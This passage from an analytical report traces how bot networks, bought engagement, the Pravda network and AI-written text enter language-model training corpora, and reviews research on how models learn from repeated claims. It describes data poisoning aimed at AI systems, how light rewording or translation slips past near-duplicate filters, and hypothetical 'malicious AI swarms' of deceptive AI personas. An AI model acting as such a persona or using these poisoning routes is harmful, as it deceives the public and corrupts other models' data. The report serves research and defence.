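Gallwitz and Kreil go further and say they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Their evidence for this is weaker. They inspected only accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they could not find any bots it missed, and a well-made fake might pass a manual check. They also didn't test BotHunter, but their results are still a good reason not to treat Ng and Carley's 20% as a measurement of the share of accounts that are really bots.

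Ng and Carley note that BotHunter also classified about 20% of accounts as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, and take this as a sign that it still works. But a program that wrongly flagged a steady share of humans would also produce steady results. They also asked three language models to write 20 coronavirus tweets each. The average bot score was 0.69, so the same tweets could count as human under their cut-off of 0.7 but as automated under the 0.5 that many other studies use.

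Axios' *Bots fuel social media discourse about ICE in Minneapolis* reports a more recent estimate, for posts about the US immigration agency's operations in the city. PeakMetrics, a data intelligence company, attributed 34.5% of 2.2 million English-language mentions to bots or automated activity. This is a share of posts on X, Reddit and Instagram, so it doesn't conflict with Ng and Carley's lower share of accounts. PeakMetrics looked for signs such as repetition, new accounts and coordination with other accounts. Enthusiastic human campaigners can also show these signs, and the estimate comes without an error rate.

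According to PeakMetrics, 97% of the bot posts were reposts. If the proportion was the same in every language, original posts by bots were only about 1% of the English-language mentions. In this case bots mainly inflated the apparent popularity of what other accounts had written. Counting each text once would remove most of that inflation, but it would also remove the genuine reposts.

### Buying likes and comments

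People can rent a network of bots instead of building one. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see whether social media platforms will remove it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 accounts, published 126 posts with no political content, and bought engagement for them on seven platforms. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, as well as followers, and traced the activity to 30,011 fake accounts.

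They put the cost at €252, but they give the same total for a separate test with paid advertisements, in which they spent €130 on the adverts and €121 on fake comments. The price of the main purchase is therefore not entirely clear, though it was certainly low. At the prices they found, €10 would buy 156,000 views on X.

The researchers checked the fake accounts five weeks after the purchase and followed the engagement for four weeks.

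| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |

Deleting a fake account does not necessarily correct the counts it has inflated. On average, the platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024, but only X removed more than half of the fake engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their activity in place, so posts kept likes from accounts that no longer existed.

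User reports didn't help much. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake activity on posts the researchers showed the company, but left it on the others.

Likes, views and followers add no text, but they can affect what people write because platforms tend to show popular posts to more users, some of whom reply or repeat them. Purchased comments add text directly, so a page with one genuine comment and a hundred bought ones looks like a discussion among 101 people.

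### The Pravda network

Some campaigns create whole websites instead of accounts. The sites in the Pravda network republish content from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. The French agency Viginum, which identified the network, called it Portal Kombat. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, has studied it with the Finnish company CheckFirst. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) links the network to an IT company in Crimea.

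Most sites in the Pravda network are subdomains of one central address, each for a particular country or language. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* describes how the network translates the same material for several audiences. The French-language group, for example, includes sites for Senegal and Burkina Faso. By April 2025 the network had published more than 3.7 million articles. The sites for France (394,400) and Germany (376,700) carried the most. The network cited the news agency TASS more often than any other source, and one French-language Telegram channel accounted for 53,600 articles. The sites published around the clock, which suggests that the process is mostly automated, and output rose around events such as the 2024 European elections.

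Other counts differ. *Link by link* (2025), from ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, puts the network at 87 sites and 5.8 million articles since 2014. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* gives about 150 sites and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. The 2024 figure would leave very little of DFRLab's 3.7 million for 2023 and early 2025, so the researchers probably counted differently, but all the counts run to millions of articles.

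The Pravda Network inflates the number of apparently separate publications that carry a claim. According to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), more than twenty of the network's sites reported in February 2026, without evidence, that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister that the situation at the front was catastrophic. The articles were in several languages, so a check for identical text would not match them all. Someone who counted websites would find more than twenty sources for a claim that one operation had spread.

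Very few people seem to read the sites directly. The Decoder, a news site about AI, cites traffic data showing that one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. But ISD found 919 outside sites that had linked to a Pravda article in the year to July 2025, and reviewed one page from each of the 303 that published in English. The writers treated the article as credible on 81% of these pages and identified it as part of a Russia-aligned operation on only 3%. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Search engines often treat links as a sign of trust, so even a page that links to a Pravda article to refute it can make the article easier to find.

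Researchers have documented the network's output well, but they disagree about its purpose. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the main aim was probably to influence AI systems rather than human readers. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls this intention almost certain. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reasons: the sites repeat the same articles, are awkward to use and attract few visitors, which makes more sense if they are meant for web crawlers. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

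This evidence is indirect. Dougan's remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that the people who run Pravda had adopted it. Low traffic could also mean that the sites failed to find readers, or that a contractor was paid per article. An opinion piece, *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, notes that some researchers think the network exists to show Western observers how influential Russia is. The network also lets readers in the European Union see material from outlets under sanctions.

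Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of successful grooming and suggest that chatbots may cite such sites because of data voids. This doesn't rule out an intent to influence AI, since an operation can fail at its aim. On present evidence, that aim is plausible, but "almost certain" is too strong. Whatever the operators' motives, a crawler can collect the same number of pages.

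### AI personas and swarms

Most of the campaigns described so far leave traces because they repeat themselves. Language models can remove many of those traces by giving each fake person a consistent character and distinct wording. Schroeder and colleagues warn about "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. They need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms at once.

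A swarm of agents could make an opinion look like the majority view by posting it in many different communities, in the style of each one. The agents could also like one another's posts. Members would see several seemingly unconnected people agreeing, and some might change their minds or repeat the opinion themselves. Some of the additional posts would then come from real people who hold the view, so removing the fake accounts would no longer restore the original balance.

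This would make the campaign's posts much harder to filter out. Removing copies doesn't catch reworded text, and methods that look for accounts with suspiciously similar behaviour would also work poorly if each agent kept its own schedule. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and expect them to depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

Swarms of this kind are still a prediction. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later paper with the same lead author. They distinguish swarms from two simpler practices: using AI to produce content and centrally managing a set of invented people. They expect operations that combine humans and AI to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while models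 translate and vary the messages. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, with no detectable loss of credibility in a survey experiment.

Recent cases look more like these simpler practices. *This Week In Disinformation 19* (The Disinformation Observer, 2026) describes at least 325 AI-generated accounts that posted coordinated pro-Trump content on four platforms. Nobody has established who made them, so it is hard to tell how much of the work people did. Cyabra, a company that contributed to the NATO centre's experiment, has found fake accounts that use AI-generated text and images to join existing conversations instead of posting spam in bulk.

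The lack of evidence for swarms is only mildly reassuring, because a swarm that worked as intended would be hard to recognise. This difficulty is also a reason to be careful about claims that swarms already shape public debate, since almost any lively online discussion could look like the work of a well-disguised swarm.

Even if researchers could identify every fake account, the remaining posts would reflect only the opinions of people who use social media. The paper that found no clear evidence of autonomous swarms is mainly about Africa, where an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and officials who use social media to judge public feeling could mistake a manufactured online consensus for national opinion. In a country where most people are offline, even a genuine consensus on social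 media could mislead them.

### Opposing campaigns and unknown effects

Campaigns do not all favour the same side, which makes them harder to correct for. In the Minneapolis case, PeakMetrics found that pro-ICE bots dominated on X, while bots spread anti-ICE posts widely on Reddit. Datasets from X and Reddit would therefore need corrections in opposite directions.

The accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rented were also politically mixed. They mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial products, but on X some reposted criticism of the Biden administration, and on Bluesky some followed accounts that criticised Donald Trump. Others followed pages opposed to Argentina's president or promoted Kremlin messages on VKontakte. Accounts on four platforms amplified praise of China's military. This variety makes sense if the sellers work for anyone who pays.

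Opposing campaigns of equal size make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. If 600,000 genuine posts support one view and 400,000 support another, and a campaign on each side adds 500,000, the majority's share falls from 60% to 55%. Larger campaigns would bring it closer to 50%, but as long as they are equal in size, they can't reverse the majority.

The amount of text a campaign produces also doesn't show whether it persuaded anyone. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election, but according to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This doesn't prove that the operation failed completely, because the agency may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust. King and colleagues could not measure how much the Chinese government's posts distracted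 people.

A campaign can distort a record of what the public thinks even if it has little effect on the public. A post can persuade people only if they see it and take it seriously, but it can change how common a view appears in a collection of web text just by being online when someone collects the text.

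## How campaign material gets into training data

Many automatic decisions determine whether a language model learns from a web page, and few of them depend on whether the page's claims are true or how many people believe them. Common Crawl makes the first ones for most public training corpora.

### Finding pages

Common Crawl's software finds addresses in links on public pages and in sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, explained this in answer to Hugo (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, a thread on the project's forum. The software can't collect everything, and Common Crawl puts each round at about three billion pages. In reply to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel described the crawl as a stratified sample, which takes more pages from registered domains with a higher rank. The rank comes from harmonic centrality.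 For a domain *x*, this is

*H*(*x*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*y*, *x*),

where the sum runs over every other domain *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain that links to *x* directly adds 1, and a domain two links away adds ½.

A campaign therefore gains little by adding pages to a domain it already has. Most of the Pravda network's sites are subdomains of one central address, so they should share a single allowance. Links from other domains raise a domain's rank, so the hundreds of sites that ISD found linking to Pravda articles probably helped the crawler collect more of those articles.

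A personal website with few links gets a small allowance, but there are many such sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sorted the domains in Common Crawl into tiers by a related measure of how well linked they are. The two lowest tiers, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, held 99% of the domains and 70.5% of the pages with usable text.

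Well-linked pages also appear in crawl after crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) models the web as a permanent core, which every crawl captures, and a changing remainder, which each crawl only samples. If the core is a fraction *κ* of the web and a crawl captures a fraction *c* of the remainder, the core's share of the crawl is *κ* / (*κ* + (1 − *κ*)*c*). For example, with a core of 20% and a capture rate of 30%, the core makes up 45% of the crawl. Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

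### Sites that turn crawlers away

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* says its crawler will stay away from sites that bar it. People who post on a forum or social network usually can't make this choice, because the platform's owner writes the file.

Reputable news sites bar AI crawlers much more often than unreliable sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Its 2025 data show a large difference in the sites' written rules, but not in every test of what the sites actually did.

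| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Bar at least one AI crawler in robots.txt | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Bar OpenAI's training crawler | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Bar Common Crawl's crawler | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Refuse requests that use the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The first row counts only sites that had a robots.txt file. In September 2023 the same figures were 23% and 4.6%, so the gap has widened quickly. For the last row, the researchers requested each site's homepage under the name ClaudeBot and recorded whether the site refused. Misinformation sites refused as often as reputable ones, although hardly any of them barred ClaudeBot in robots.txt. When the researchers used another Anthropic crawler's name, the refusal rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference in actual access therefore seems smaller than the difference in robots.txt rules.

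These percentages are also shares of sites, not of text. Suppose that 60 of 100 news sites bar a crawler, but each of the other 40 publishes ten times as many pages as each of the 60. The crawler then loses only 13% of the pages.

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared the text in the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large English corpus built from Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The partisan figures probably cover only text from sites with a known political leaning, since they would be implausibly high for the whole web. Politically balanced sites block OpenAI's crawler more often than strongly partisan ones (18.5% against about 7%), so blocking could explain part of the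 shift, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim this.

A ban in robots.txt doesn't always keep text out of a model. The Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, for example, bar other AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's, an exception that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Some crawlers have reportedly ignored robots.txt. In June 2024, press reports said Perplexity's crawler was doing so, and the next month 26 reputable news sites barred it completely. Datasets also retain text collected before a ban. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that now bar Common Crawl from the same pages.

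The study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues is good evidence that misinformation sites post fewer restrictions. Models plausibly learn from more misinformation as a result, but this has not been established, and the study did not examine any training data.

### From web page to training text

Crawlers save a page's code, and other software has to extract the readable text. Visokay and colleagues could extract at least 500 characters from only 58% of the pages that Common Crawl had captured since 2019. A cut-off like theirs would exclude any page containing only a short comment.

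The choice of extraction software affects which web pages end up in training data. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common programs on the same pages and put the results through identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one program, only 39% survived with more than one. For about 8% of the larger sites, a single program accounted for at least 80% of the surviving pages. Models trained on the three versions scored about equally well on standard language tests, so a developer could not tell from those scores that some sites had mostly disappeared. One program, jusText, is designed to find full sentences, while another, trafilatura, is also designed to keep lists, tables and comments. A developer who picks jusText for technical reasons may therefore lose more of the comments that ordinary readers wrote.

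Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, describe the next steps for a public corpus in more than 1,000 languages. Software sorts the documents by language, searches each language for near copies and keeps one document from each group. The search compares sequences of five consecutive words. If two documents have a fraction *s* of their distinct sequences in common, the standard formula for this method gives the probability of a match as

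1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

where 8 and 14 are the settings that Penedo and colleagues used. The probability is 92% when *s* is 0.8 but only 5% when *s* is 0.5. Changing every tenth word of an article alters half of its five-word sequences. The two versions then share a third of all their distinct sequences, and the probability of a match falls to about 0.2%. Light rewording is thus enough to get a campaign's copies through. Translations get through as well, because the search never compares one language with another.

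Some developers then put part of the repetition back. Penedo and colleagues record how many copies each document had and repeat some documents up to ten times. They give the most weight to the copy counts at which their quality filters had removed the fewest documents. In French, the filters removed more than average of both the unique pages and the most heavily copied ones, so neither group got extra weight. An earlier scheme they describe used a document with two to five copies three times and one with more than 1,000 copies ten times. A campaign would gain from mass posting under that scheme, but a message it had posted more than 1,000 times would be used only ten times. The same would be true of a petition that 1,001 real people had posted.

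Quality filters mostly test the form of a text. FineWeb2's filters, for instance, check how often words repeat and how many lines end with punctuation. A translated article from state media can easily pass such tests, while a page of short, informal comments may fail. Developers have to add a separate step to remove known propaganda.

However, filters sometimes favour individuals over institutions. *AboutMe* (2024) used the self-descriptions on websites to study whose pages common filters keep. Almost all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even on the same topic. But those individuals had their own websites, which most people don't. The filters also favoured the topics of the text their developers had chosen as a model of quality. Filters based on Wikipedia, for example, favoured pages about entertainment and science.

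Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced a tool that sorts web pages by topic and format, and showed that quality filtering changes the mix. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, used the tool to sort their web text into 24 topics. They split each topic into 20 quality tiers and adjusted how much they took from each of the resulting 480 groups.

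Giving less weight to politics as a topic reduces the amount of political text but doesn't change the balance of views within it. Dropping the lower quality tiers can change that balance if one side's documents score higher, as with the quality filter described earlier.

### Tracing campaigns from the crawl to a model

In April 2026 DFRLab published an audit of material from three influence operations and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The researchers searched Common Crawl for this material, then looked for traces of it in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been post-trained as an assistant. They gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original wording.

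The clearest positive result came from an RT article of January 2023, which repeated a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word. A match this close is not plausibly a coincidence, so the article was almost certainly in the training data. The training copy may not have come from Common Crawl, though, since other sites could have copied the article. The test also doesn't show that the model would repeat the claim in answer to a question.

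By contrast, the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of them during 2023. Meta applies its own filters, which may have removed the pages. But models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and the model may have learned from a page without being able to reproduce it. The failure to reproduce the pages is therefore weak evidence that Meta left them out.

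Glassbridge is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Its pages load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software does not run JavaScript, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Ordinary discussions that load the same way would be missing too.

Press releases on Glassbridge sites could be loaded without JavaScript, and some reached the model. The model reproduced almost all of a release about a Chinese state television documentary on the Iraq War. It also gave the correct phone numbers and addresses from announcements by firms linked to the network.

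The number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. The site's robots.txt file and sitemap make its pages easy to collect, and DFRLab suspects that its rank also improved. But the site grew much faster than the archived part of it. The researchers could not test whether Llama had learned from these pages, because the model's training data end in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

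Forty thousand pages would be only 0.002% of a single crawl of two billion pages. DFRLab still considers it almost certain that they will skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit does not test this prediction. The effect would depend on how many of the pages survive filtering and how much other text covers the same subjects.

Finding a page in a crawl does not prove that a model was trained on its content, and the empty Glassbridge pages are the clearest example. DFRLab gives the same warning and adds that nobody can reconstruct a model's training data exactly by prompting it. It also notes that the Llama model was about two generations behind the leading systems. The audit used too few examples to estimate what proportion of campaign material gets through. Other researchers have searched CulturaX, a public training corpus, for Chinese state-scripted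 news, so they did not have to infer what the corpus contained from a model's output.

### Text written by AI

Crawlers also collect a growing amount of text that AI wrote or edited. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector run on English pages from the Internet Archive classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, found signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but Pew could date only 10% to 15% of pages, and these may not be typical.

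Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, AI had generated or edited text on 24% of pages in all languages and 33% of English-only pages. The English figure is more than three times Pew's 10% for the previous month, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors, but this correction probably explains only a small part of the gap. In their tests on unfamiliar English text, the detector caught about 73% of fully AI-generated documents. Pew's version wrongly flagged roughly 1% of human pages. With these two rates, the correction used earlier for bot detectors raises Pew's 10% to about 13%. For the corrected figure to reach 33%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI text.

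Other choices must account for the rest. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little text, and they seem to have used a looser cut-off, since the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of their English pages from before 2022. AI probably had a part in between a tenth and a third of English pages by mid-2026.

None of these figures measures propaganda. Dolezal and colleagues attribute most of the growth to economic incentives, and a shop that generates its product descriptions with AI is not spreading propaganda. Humans also write a lot of propaganda. The Chinese officials in Zhanggong appear to have written their posts themselves, so even a perfect AI detector would classify those posts as human.

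AI authorship doesn't show whether anyone believes what a text says. One person can generate a thousand opinion articles without believing or even reading them. But someone who uses AI to translate or tidy up an argument may sincerely hold the view, and AI-text detectors are meant to flag that text too. Deleting everything they flag would remove some genuine opinions and keep propaganda written by people.

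AI text could still make opinion look more uniform than it is. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-generated or AI-assisted websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites, and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They also found greater similarity in months with more AI text, but this is weaker evidence because AI text became more common over the period, and anything else that increased would show the same pattern. They found no significant decline in factual accuracy. A new model trained on such pages learns partly from what earlier models wrote, including their estimates of what most people think.

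### Small languages and obscure topics

The same campaign makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. If 10,000 of its pages pass every filter, they make up about 0.01% of the documents in a language with 100 million others, but half of those in a language with 10,000 others. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In any of the rest, the campaign's pages would outnumber all other documents.

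Training text in small languages also contains little ordinary opinion to offset a campaign's material. In 70% of FineWeb2's language-script pairs, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. These documents are useful for learning a language but show little of what its speakers think about current politics.

Sorting by language is also less reliable for small languages. Penedo and colleagues note that more than 90% of the text that software assigns to a small language is sometimes in a larger, related one. They removed many such pages by looking for words typical of the small language, but kept pages that failed this test if the web address contained a term such as the language's name or code. A network that gives each language its own subdomain could benefit from this exception, although they do not report this happening.

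The same arithmetic applies to obscure topics in English. If 1,000 campaign pages repeat a claim about Ukraine and 5,000 other pages discuss it, the campaign supplies a sixth of the pages about it. Changing the total amount of text about a topic as broad as politics would not correct this share. DFRLab thinks the biological laboratories story is especially likely to affect models because few non-Russian sources covered it. Even when reputable newspapers have refuted a claim, their articles may be missing from the newest crawls, because nearly half of reputable news sites now bar Common Crawl.

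## What language models learn from repeated claims

When a claim often follows a certain kind of text in the training data, pretraining makes a model more likely to produce the claim after similar text. In the earlier example, where "support" was the next word 70 times out of 100, the best value for its probability *p* was 0.7. The slope of the average penalty shows why. It is

−0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*),

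which is zero at *p* = 0.7. Below that point, raising *p* reduces the penalty, and above it, raising *p* increases the penalty.

Exaggerating the majority increases the average penalty. With natural logarithms, it is 0.61 at *p* = 0.7, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.76 at 0.9. A model that inflated the majority to 90% would do worse than one that treated the two words as equally likely, because it would incur a large penalty each time "oppose" came up.

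The same holds for any number of possible continuations. As *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains, the average penalty equals a constant plus a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data, so it is lowest when the two match. The model's probabilities are reliable if the data represent what it is supposed to predict. A model that learned perfectly from a crawl would reproduce the visible share, including any distortion.

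People express the same opinion in many ways, so it matters whether models match the frequencies of meanings or only of words. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, were roughly calibrated when they answered directly instead of reasoning step by step.

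Their explanation again relies on the penalty. If a model were 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of its favoured answer. Training tends to make such easy improvements. The study used questions with correct answers, so it did not test opinions, but it suggests that a campaign's reworded posts, which survive the removal of copies, can add up in training as support for one view.

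Varied wording may even help a model learn. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a small set of texts that described fictional chatbots, such as one that always replies in German. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 imitated the chatbots correctly at most 6% of the time, hardly better than the 2% without fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases instead, it succeeded 17% of the time.

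If models learn opinions from how often they appear in text, their answers should follow their training data even where the public disagrees. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared eight models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with a survey in which at least 1,500 people gave their views on each case. They also searched five public training corpora for documents about the cases and used another model to rate how much each document supported the court's decision. The models' answers correlated strongly with the documents but not with the survey.

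This evidence is useful because it compares text and people directly, but it shows only a correlation. Just two of the eight models were trained on the exact corpus that the researchers searched. The ratings also matched human judgements imperfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.68 on a sample of 80 documents.

A model can learn a different share of support for each type of text, rather than a single overall share. Suppose its training data contains 600 state news articles and 400 forum posts about a policy, and that 95% of the articles and 30% of the posts support it. Overall support is 69%, but a model that can recognise each type of page gets the lowest training penalty by assigning support a probability of 95% in an article and 30% in a forum post. Its answer to a user then depends partly on which type of text the conversation resembles.

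### Style and apparent agreement

Conflicting claims can influence a language model unequally even when they appear in equal numbers of texts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in two styles. They fine-tuned Meta's 2023 model LLaMA2-7B on the same number of texts in each style and measured which version of the facts it assigned a higher probability. The newspaper version scored higher than the social media version on 60.7% of test statements and higher than the version written like a novel on 63.9%. Correctly spelled text scored higher than badly spelled text on 59.5%. If only frequency mattered, all three figures would be close to 50%.

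The model favored newspapers over novels even when the test statements read like a novel, so it was not simply matching the style of the test. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour newspaper style because newspapers usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting facts to two groups of made-up newspapers and added neutral texts that supported one group more often than the other. The model then favoured the group with more support, even on facts that no neutral text mentioned. When both groups had equal support, the preference disappeared.

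Berglund and colleagues found a similar result with two fictional sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included text that agreed with one of the sources. When that text agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, the model repeated TechNews's description for 92% of the other 20 chatbots, although both sources had described these 20 equally often.

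Learning which sources are reliable is useful, but in both experiments "reliable" meant only that a source agreed with other training text. If a campaign wrote most of the training text on a subject, its outlets would agree with most of that text, and the model might learn to give them more weight. Neither study tested this with real propaganda. State media's formal articles pass quality filters more easily than ordinary people's comments, and the model may also give them more weight.

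### Scattered errors and consistent ones

People who make honest mistakes often make different ones, while a campaign repeats the same claim. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) studied this difference by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one dataset. In another, all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, so the wrong answers were consistent with one another.

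Krestnikov then added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written, and calculated

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(wrong)].

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%, since correct and wrong solutions were equally common. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) scored 59.0%, a modest preference for correct solutions. Smaller models scored below 50% on the same data, partly because they gave probability to solutions that had never appeared. When the errors followed a single false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8% and models with up to 3 billion parameters scored between 49% and 51%, showing no meaningful preference for correct solutions.

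The one exception came when a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solutions then scored 55.6%. Krestnikov cannot fully explain this result, but it shows that consistency does not always protect an error.

Frequency mattered a lot when the errors were consistent. When they outnumbered correct solutions by 60 to 40, the model gave the wrong solution a higher probability in 72% of direct comparisons, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. Random errors had less effect. When each correct solution competed with four of them, it received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have received if probability had matched frequency.

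The paper's title refers to the idea that a model compresses its training data, and that a single false rule is as easy to compress as the truth. Krestnikov's experiments did not confirm this, and the current version of the paper keeps it only as motivation. An explanation based on how predictable the errors are fits the results better. When one digit in a problem determined which of about ten errors would appear, the correct solutions' share fell to between 43% and 45%. Krestnikov warns that this may show lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a shift towards the errors. The correct solution was still more probable than the error that the digit selected.

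A coordinated script resembles the single false rule because a model can predict its answer from the question. More than twenty Pravda sites gave the same account of what Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister. If twenty people had misremembered a real conversation, they would probably have given several different accounts, and the model would have had to divide its probability among them. False claims about public opinion can work the same way, because a campaign repeats one figure for the size of a majority, whereas honest guesses vary.

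This is only an analogy. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and most political questions do not have one correct answer. But consistent wording can help a minority opinion even on those questions. Suppose that 60% of texts oppose a policy, using six equally common sentences, and 40% support it with one scripted sentence. A model that matches these frequencies gives the scripted sentence a probability of 40% and each of the others 10%. If software draws sentences at random according to these probabilities, it will express opposition 60% of the time. If it always chooses the most probable sentence, it will produce the scripted one every time.

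### Repetition at answer time

Repetition can also influence a model through the pages it receives when it answers a question. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 openly available models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, which the models could not have learned in training. Each version of a fact appeared in a table with the name of an invented source. The model had to choose one version, and the researchers measured how much the source names changed the probability of each choice. Government agencies usually had the most influence, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last.

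The researchers then tested three arrangements that set social media users against a government agency. The middle column shows how much each arrangement changed the models' preference between the two sides, compared with one ordinary table from each side.

| Tables supporting the social media version | Average change | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
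| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The first and second arrangements have the same number of sources, but only the one with two tables overturned the preference for the government. Showing one user's table twice had almost as much effect as adding a second user. The models therefore responded much more to repetition than to the number of independent sources. An instruction that simple repetition should not influence the choice weakened the effect but usually did not eliminate it.

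This experiment tests how models use text in their prompts, not what they learn from repetition in training. It also used tables and a choice between two equally plausible facts, so the effect could be smaller for ordinary web pages or when other information makes the repeated claim less plausible. Removing identical tables would have solved the problem here, but the same method would miss reworded or translated versions of one article.

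### Planted triggers and changed opinions

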